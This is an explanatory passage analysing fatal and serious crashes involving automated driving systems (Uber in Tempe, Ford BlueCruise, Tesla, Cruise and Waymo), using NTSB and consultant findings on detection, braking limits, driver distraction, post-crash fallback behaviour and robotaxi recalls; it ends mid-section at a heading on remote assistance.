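At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 travelling at 39 mph hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide, street-lit road at a spot with no crosswalk. Uber was using the car to test its own driverless system on a mapped route that its fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. The Uber employee at the wheel, like a Level 2 driver, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

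According to the NTSB's final report, the car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away. No sensor failed, but the software kept changing its classification of her, which changed its prediction of where she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
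| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

These changes mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its type, which suggested where it was probably going, and its earlier positions. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the type changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and usually treated the woman as stationary. If the new type lasted for another reading, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Until the last moments, neither prediction put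 her in front of the car.

Even if the software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted at first that she would cross, because it did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted this from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained them for it.

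At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer do so, and it registered an emergency for the first time.

### What Uber's one-second delay cost

Uber's software defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. When it detected an emergency, it held back its braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

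If the danger remained after the delay, the car would brake up to those limits, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert sounded, but it is unclear whether the car began to slow down gradually.

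The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. The speeds that the NTSB recorded imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software registered the emergency, and it was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 m/s). Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². This was more than the software allowed, but less than the 9 m/s² that police determined the car could manage on that road, so full braking, applied instantly, would have stopped the car just short of her.

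With Uber's limits on braking, the car would have taken more than a second to reach full braking force. Even without the delay before braking, those limits meant the car would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph. This estimate ignores the chance that she would have walked out of the car's path as it slowed. The larger problem was that the software had tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting a collision.

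The Volvo also had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing competing commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. Slowing down gave her time to get out of the way in 17 variations, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

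Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in a good result. Better evidence comes from Thatcham Research in the UK, which restaged the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The backup that came with the car would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

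After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking should take priority. It removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through newer software and reported that it recognised the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. The sensors had evidently collected enough information to prevent the crash. The result is weak evidence of how the new software would handle an unfamiliar situation, because its developers already knew about this one.

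### What the Tempe operator could see

The car's camera showed much less than a person could see. In its video, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four nights later, police repeated the approach with an officer in similar dark clothing holding a bicycle. The officer driving the car reported seeing the stand-in from 637 feet (194 metres).

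However, the car had been coming out of a bend, and drivers in a bend do not usually scan beyond their own lane. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The lower figure roughly matches the time available on the straight section of road, which the car entered 3.9 seconds and about 74 metres before impact. Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² would have taken about 29 metres, leaving 2.3 seconds to start braking. Google's professional test drivers took less than a second on average to respond to automation failures.

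About 6 seconds before impact, the Uber operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about 1 second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction at the time.

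The operator looked down repeatedly during the drive, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same street without incident.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because of her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against complacency. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

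### San Antonio: a clear view and no reaction

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit it from behind at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died. The NTSB found no record of braking or evasive steering by either the Ford or its driver.

The road was straight, dry and lit. The Ford's driver had a clear view for 1,300 feet (396 metres), a distance the car covered in about 12 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 80 metres to stop, so a driver who recognised the hazard immediately would have had about 9.5 seconds to start braking.

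Nobody would have recognised it that early, though, because at night a distant stopped car looks much like a moving one. The NTSB considers that, with so little traffic around, the main clue would have been the Honda appearing to grow as the Ford approached. To a driver approaching at 74.7 mph, a stopped car 1.8 metres wide appears to widen by only about 0.02 degrees per second at 396 metres and about 0.34 degrees per second at 100 metres.

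Some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, though neither the Ford's driver nor a witness remembered seeing any. The hazard was therefore hard to recognise, but the witness, who was driving ahead of the Ford and watching the road, narrowly avoided the Honda with a quick lane change.

The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The car alerted him 29 seconds before impact and again at 8 seconds, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least 5 seconds. It had not warned him about the Honda, which was about 267 metres ahead at the second alert. He could still have stopped if he had begun to brake within 5.6 seconds of that alert.

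Instead, he went back to alternating between the screen and the road. In the last 5 seconds, each look at the screen lasted 1 to 1.6 seconds. The NTSB report gives two figures for his total time looking at the road in those 5 seconds. Its account of the recorded data lists three glances totalling at most 0.4 seconds, while its analysis puts the total at about 1 second. His final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. The car gave no further alert because even a glance that short reset its timer.

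A driver who looks back at the road can still respond too late to avoid a crash. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds before a collision, just as drivers looked back at the road. After looking away for less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and none crashed. After looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. These volunteers were driving by hand, so they had no reason to expect the car to respond for them.

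Investigators cannot tell whether the Ford's sensors missed the Honda completely or detected it with too little confidence to brake. The module that should have recorded what they detected saved nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Data from another module show that emergency braking was switched on, but the car never sent a signal to activate it. Even if the sensors had detected the Honda, cruise control would not have slowed for it because of Ford's 65 mph rule.

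The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and the NTSB concluded that he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was driver distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation and likely involved the navigation system. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane. Investigators never established why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit in Texas.

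### Philadelphia: detection 0.4 seconds before impact

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E on hands-free BlueCruise hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Mach-E was traveling at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane ahead. The crash killed the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the car, and the Prius driver, who was standing beside it.

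The road curved to the right over a slight crest, so the Ford's driver could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away if nothing was blocking the view. Speed made a large difference to how much time that gave her:

| Speed | Time in view | Distance needed to stop at 7 m/s² | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph (the limit) | 7.9 s | 29 m | 6.5 s |
| 71 mph | 5.0 s | 72 m | 2.8 s |

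A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford may have reduced this time further. It swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Genesis could have hidden the Elantra from the Ford's driver until it changed lanes, but the Ford's recording did not go back far enough to show when that happened. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had enough time at least to begin avoiding the crash. At 71 mph, a driver who needed the average 2.7 seconds to take over would have had almost no time to spare, even with a clear view.

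In this crash, the module that had failed in San Antonio did record the last two seconds. From 2.0 to 1.8 seconds before impact, the combined radar and camera system reported a moving vehicle ahead and to the right, probably the Genesis. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, it reported no vehicle. The stationary Elantra first appeared in the data at 0.4 seconds, 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The car requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, but investigators could not establish whether it sounded.

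The forward camera also saved one picture every second. The picture from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead and what looks like a person beside it, but the software was reporting no vehicle at that moment. By the time of the detection, 0.4 seconds before impact, even instant braking at 1 g would have reduced the impact speed only to about 62 mph. Such a car can brake no harder than about 1 g.

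The 23-year-old driver had been using hands-free mode for almost a minute and a half. Twenty-six seconds before impact, the system alerted her for looking away, and 3 seconds later it recorded her eyes on the road. It also recorded her as looking ahead throughout the last 5 seconds, but a picture from 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, phone-like object above the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone, although investigators could not examine it.

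She had also been drinking. The NTSB used a hospital test from about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. Cannabis may have impaired her further. She told police she had been driving no faster than 64 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. It also said her speed contributed to the crash, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run that fast in a work zone. Ford's map still showed the old limit of 55 mph, and its optional speed assistant let drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

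NTSB (2026) announced that overreliance had contributed to both Ford crashes. The evidence is stronger for the San Antonio crash. The Philadelphia driver did not give the NTSB an interview, and investigators did not know how much she had used BlueCruise before. They inferred overreliance from the earlier alert and from the way she held her phone, which avoided further alerts. Their inference is plausible, but someone that drunk might also have held a phone and crashed in a car with no automation.

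### Katy: a driver who overrode the software

On 19 June 2026, at about 8 p.m., a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a T-junction in Katy, near Houston, in daylight and clear weather. It hit a house at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone and killed a person inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026).

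The car's data show that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) cites documents that put the override seconds before the crash.

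The pedal data show that the accelerator was fully pressed, but not whether the driver pressed it deliberately, mistook it for the brake or lost consciousness. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that he told police he had passed out, and that there were phone searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". He faces a manslaughter charge.

In its July report, the NTSB said that every aspect of the crash remained under investigation and that it had not yet determined a probable cause. Some coverage went further. The Next Web, for example, said the NTSB had found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash. The report does say that the driver "overrode" the software, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the software had switched off. The report does not describe what the software was doing about the steering, or whether the car gave any warning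 before the junction.

Even so, the crash illustrates a risk of letting a human take control at any moment. A supervising driver can prevent a crash only if the car responds immediately to the pedals and steering wheel, but such a car will usually respond just as quickly to a driver's mistake. The operator of Uber's test car could also end automated driving by braking, steering or accelerating. Designers could make the car resist an input that looks dangerous, such as full acceleration towards a house, but then it might also resist a driver who is accelerating out of danger.

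### How the four crashes compare

The times in this table assume braking at 7 m/s² and a driver who recognised the hazard as soon as it came into view, so they are upper limits on the time available to avoid each crash by braking alone.

| Crash | Warning about the hazard | Time to start braking | What the human did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | 0.2 s before impact | 2.3 s after leaving the bend | Looked at a phone, then steered too late |
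| San Antonio | None known | 9.5 s | Looked mostly at the navigation screen |
| Philadelphia | Requested in the last 0.2 s | 2.8 s or less | Faced forward, probably using a phone |
| Katy | Not reported | Not applicable | Pressed the accelerator fully |

The two Ford crashes were effectively silent failures, since any warning came too late to use. The Tempe crash was also a silent failure until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software recognised the danger. For the next second, Uber's design kept it from alerting the operator. An alert then would probably have achieved little, because she looked up at about the same time anyway. The published findings on the Katy crash don't establish that the automation made an error for the driver to catch.

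The San Antonio driver had the clearest chance to intervene in time. The Tempe operator had less time, but enough for a trained person with a foot near the brake, as Uber's rules required. In Philadelphia, even an attentive driver may have had too little time to stop because of the car's speed and the swerving Genesis, but steering around the Elantra or braking late might still have saved lives.

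The drivers were also inattentive in different ways. In Tempe and San Antonio, they were looking away from the road, and an effective alert might have made them look back. The driver in Philadelphia was already facing the road, so an alert designed only to make drivers look ahead would have made no difference.

### What these crashes cannot show

Twenty-three minutes before the fatal crash, the Uber operator looked at her phone for 26.5 seconds, far longer than she did just before the crash. Investigators examined that longer look only because someone later died. Similar looks usually go unrecorded, so these four crashes cannot show how risky a single look is.

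We also cannot tell from these cases whether automation made these people inattentive. Drivers of ordinary cars also use phones and drive drunk, and about 30% of US traffic deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver. To measure automation's effect, researchers would need to compare similar drivers on similar roads with and without it.

Whether a crash is fatal depends partly on factors unrelated to the automation or its supervisor. Both Ford drivers had only minor injuries. In Philadelphia, the people who died were outside their car or climbing out of it. If the same failure had happened a few minutes earlier or later, it might have caused only a damaged bumper, or no crash, and the NTSB would probably never have investigated.

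Even fatal crashes can escape notice, and less serious ones are presumably easier to miss. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from a post by the driver on an online forum that Ford staff monitor. It learned about the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. The NTSB knew about that crash only because a police officer had asked whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise.

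Investigators also had more data on some drivers than on others. Uber's test car recorded video of the operator for the whole trip, so investigators could show that she habitually looked away. The Fords' driver cameras saved detailed gaze data for only the last 5 seconds, and investigators had to infer the rest from a few alerts. Without such data, they would have had to rely largely on what drivers said. The recordings contradicted the Uber operator's account of the tablet, the San Antonio driver's account of his attention and the Philadelphia driver's account of her speed.

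## What does a driverless car do when there is nobody to hand over to?

When something goes wrong, a Level 4 car must detect the problem, keep enough control to steer and brake, and find somewhere to stop, all on its own. Backup parts can keep the steering and brakes working. Detecting the problem and choosing the right response are harder, and a car that gets either wrong can do more damage by trying to recover than by staying still.

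### Spare brakes, steering and computers

A robotaxi has nobody to brake or steer if its computer fails, so designers duplicate the parts it needs to stop safely. They typically add a second way to brake, a second steering motor, a second computer and a separate power supply. Software monitors the parts continuously, for example by comparing the speeds of the four wheels or checking whether the steering turned as far as the computer commanded. If a part fails, its backup takes over, and the car usually ends the trip because it no longer has a spare.

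Suppose the main brakes fail once in 100,000 hours of driving and the backup is equally reliable. If the car stops within 10 seconds of the first failure, the chance that the backup also fails in that time is about 1 in 36 million. But the backup may already have failed without anyone noticing. If the car tests it only once every 20 hours, the average chance that it is already broken when needed is about 1 in 10,000.

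A shared cause, such as water in a connector or a bug in common software, is worse because it could disable both sets of brakes at once. If 1 failure in 100 does this, a car loses all braking once in 10 million hours. A fleet of 4,500 cars driving 10 hours a day would reach 10 million hours in about seven months. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why engineers worry more about what the two systems share than about how reliable each one is.

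Duplicating the computer also does little to help when the software misinterprets a scene, since two computers running the same software will usually make the same mistake.

### Carry on, pull over or stop

Once a driverless car detects a fault, it needs a rule for what to do next. Cruise, the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, based its rule on how much driving ability the car had left. The rule appears in the investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

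| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Switches to a secondary system, slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions |
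| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The ranking is sensible because a car that can do less should stop sooner. But the danger of stopping depends on where the car is, and a badly damaged car is the least able to reach a safer place.

A car that keeps driving after a failure exposes its passengers to a second one. Pulling over means driving further in a car that already has a problem, perhaps across another lane, and the roadside isn't always safe. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that covers a cyclist's lawsuit. She alleges that she suffered brain and spinal injuries after colliding with Waymo cars that were blocking a bike lane. In another case, a passenger climbed out through a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater, where stopping would not have helped.

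Stopping in the lane is fairly safe on a slow street. At 25 mph, a following driver who takes 3 seconds to start braking and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 42 metres. On a motorway at 67 mph, the same driver needs about 154 metres. A robotaxi stopped there is also the kind of obstacle that the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia did not brake for.

The term "minimal risk condition" is therefore misleading. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. His paper, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, examines the best-documented case of a recovery that went wrong.

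### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at Market and 5th Streets in San Francisco. The robotaxi was in the right-hand lane, with the Nissan to its left. On the far side of the junction, a woman began to cross in front of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She got past the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

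Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with the authorities afterwards, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. The times below come from Exponent's analysis, and the first two speeds are Koopman's readings of its graphs.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the road | 5.5 mph |
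| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
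| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Police found that driver most at fault and also cited the woman for a violation. Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, the robotaxi would have had to apply the brakes no later than the moment she landed in its lane. It sent the command about half a second later, and only because it had detected something in the road ahead. By then, its software no longer reliably recognised her as a person. Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too, since people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect.

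The robotaxi had an earlier chance to avoid hitting the woman. The Nissan struck her in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, when the robotaxi was still more than 20 metres from the point where it later hit her. Braking at 7 m/s² from 17.6 mph takes less than 5 metres. Exponent nevertheless wrote that the second collision may have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the first, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's route, but not whether the woman and the Nissan might hit each other.

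Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed before that, during the 2.6 seconds when the woman was walking through its lane. It sped up because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived, but accelerating towards her left it less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman argues that the acceleration may also have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk.

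### A recovery that made the injury worse

So far the robotaxi had been slow to react to a crash that someone else started. What it did next was its own error.

Cruise's software estimated how serious a collision was and then selected a way of stopping. The choice depended partly on whether the impact was to the front, rear or side, which the software calculated from the object's tracked position just before contact. According to Exponent's analysis for Cruise, the woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

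The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but it wrongly registered a side impact, for which its instructions were to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It would probably have stayed where it was if it had identified the point of impact correctly or if the map had been right.

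One of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them.

A further misdiagnosis ended the manoeuvre. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others. The monitoring software classified this as a faulty wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car over the next 3 seconds. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise had programmed the car to move up to 100 feet (30 metres) to find a place to stop, so the software's error spared her a much longer dragging.

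Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or brake, and no code that failed to run as designed, so redundant hardware would have made no difference. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact, and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

### When should a car move after a crash?

Earlier that year, Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly stopped in San Francisco traffic, and in August a long line of them blocked streets in the North Beach district. Koopman suspects that criticism of these incidents pushed the designers towards making the cars pull over to clear the lane quickly, which is a plausible conjecture.

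The decision can be set out in the same way as the decision to brake for a possible obstacle. Let p be the chance that somebody is under or against the car, and H the harm of moving in that case. Let q be the chance that another vehicle hits the car if it stays put, and K the harm of that collision. Staying still is the better choice when

p × H > q × K

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone is trapped, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that another vehicle hits the stationary car in the next minute. Moving would make sense only if that second collision were more than 100 times as harmful as dragging a person, which it isn't on a city street at 25 mph. On an unlit motorway, a second collision is much more likely and much more harmful, and after a minor knock from another car the chance that someone is trapped may be close to zero, so moving could be the better choice.

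Koopman recommends that a car that has hit someone not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including any under the car, and that it briefly wait for remote help. The wait would have been short here, since remote workers connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman adds that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging. A person in the seat would very likely have felt the bumps, although the Tempe crash showed that a safety driver may not prevent the first impact.

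Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 2 November 2023. According to the recall notice, the collision detection system could make a car pull over when it should stay still. Cruise had by then written an update, which it said would have kept the car still on 2 October. Like Uber's rerun of the Tempe data, this tested the software only on the one case the engineers already knew about.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of not disclosing the second movement. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging, often over a bad internet connection, but did not mention it aloud. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it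 out. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead, but it interviewed nobody from the agencies, so its account gives only one side.

### Santa Monica: a car that stayed put

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road from between two vehicles. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front-right headlight.

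The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later instructed the car to move to the nearby kerb, where it stayed until police arrived.

Here the car stopped first, a human called for help, and the car cleared the lane only after somebody who had been able to assess the scene suggested it. This is close to the sequence Koopman recommends. The car briefly blocked a lane near a school, but that was a minor problem compared with moving blindly.

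The two crashes don't allow a fair comparison of the two companies, though. The girl got up and walked away, so Waymo's software never had to detect whether someone was trapped underneath. Waymo has also had more than two years to learn from Cruise's mistake. The NTSB is still investigating whether the car should have been going more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. That matters more to the child than anything the car did after hitting her. NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash.

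### When stopping is the hazard

A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain protects its passengers, and often the people around it, but it may also block someone's way. If a stopped robotaxi blocks a fire engine or an ambulance, the crew has no driver to signal to move it.

According to Maxwell's summary, CNN's investigation drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos covering hundreds of alleged incidents of various kinds. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers frequently have to help with stalled robotaxis. City leaders in Austin, Texas, said Waymo cars had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Waymo replied that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

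Both accounts can be true. A stalled car on a quiet street delays a few drivers by a minute, but one outside a burning building could lead to a death, so the number of incidents per ride is a poor measure of harm. The available complaints don't show how long responders had to wait or whether anyone was harmed as a result.

In July 2026, NHTSA warned the industry that an automated vehicle that cannot interact safely with first responders is a danger to the public (Leong, 2026, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*). It told companies to attend meetings by the end of that month and to bring solutions they could apply immediately. Emergency service leaders had told regulators that the driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, appeared to be "backsliding", with cars committing traffic violations and freezing on active roads.

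Emergency scenes are difficult for a driverless car partly because the usual rules stop applying. An officer may want it to reverse, mount the kerb or drive the wrong way down a street. Its software normally treats these moves as errors, so it rates doing nothing as the safest response. A car that fails to give way can be more dangerous than one that does nothing. In August 2023, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, injuring the robotaxi's passenger, and the DMV asked Cruise to scale back its operations.

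Human drivers mostly get confused one at a time, but robotaxis in a fleet share software, maps and a data network, so a single problem can stop many of them at once. This happened to Waymo's cars during a power cut in San Francisco.

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck in any hour, one car gets stuck per hour on average. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of ten or more getting stuck in the same hour is about 1 in 10 million. In a second fleet of the same size, cars might never get stuck individually, but a shared fault might stop all 1,000 once every 1,000 hours. The average is still one per hour, so the two fleets would appear equally reliable by that measure. A city could easily tolerate the first fleet, but the second would block hundreds of streets about every six weeks.

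Somebody then has to move the cars. Cruise sent support staff to recover vehicles that had broken down, and if a robotaxi is a converted ordinary car, a person can in principle get in and drive it away. Tesla's Cybercab makes this harder. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The agency opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety standards. Without a wheel and pedals, a passenger can't interfere the way the driver in Katy did, but a firefighter also can't use them to move the car out of the way if the software fails to.

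### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

All of these recoveries start with the car detecting that something is wrong. In 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into places they should not have entered, apparently without detecting a reason to stop.

Waymo halted freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and three other places in May, after a rider reported that a robotaxi had driven through an active work zone. In June it issued a recall over a software problem that could send the cars into closed construction zones at speed, according to *Waymo Recalls Over 3,800 Robotaxis That Might Drive Onto Closed Freeways* (Dent, 2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

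Waymo later resumed freeway rides, but on 5 November three more of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, a Waymo on a San Francisco highway tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. Drivers get no instructions from signs or road markings, but people who have never seen a traffic break tend to slow down and stay behind the police car, which Hogan attributes to common sense.

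On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market the same day (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026), but continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The company said the recent construction-zone incidents on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, which is reassuring about the cars' ability to avoid objects. But road workers rely on closed lanes being empty and may not be watching for traffic.

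Two recalls followed on 20 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person is directing traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the junction problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If so, the cars have less trouble stopping than determining when it is safe to move again. That was also the problem in the Cruise crash, which had far more serious results.

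When a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it doesn't detect the error, so none of its backups activate. The June recall evidently did not fix the problem. Keeping the cars off freeways works, because it doesn't depend on their recognising a closure, but it shrinks the operational design domain instead of repairing the software.

The DMV's restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows it has corrected the deficiencies. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported on 28 November that 11 entries into closed freeway lanes led to the latest recall and that Waymo's filing with NHTSA contained no final fix.

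## Can a remote worker catch the mistake?

Robotaxi companies employ people who can help a car remotely, but normally only after the car sends a request. A worker can therefore help a car that has stopped because its software can't determine what to do. But a car that drives into a closed lane without detecting the closure sends no request, and at Waymo nobody watches it continuously.

### Answering, suggesting and driving

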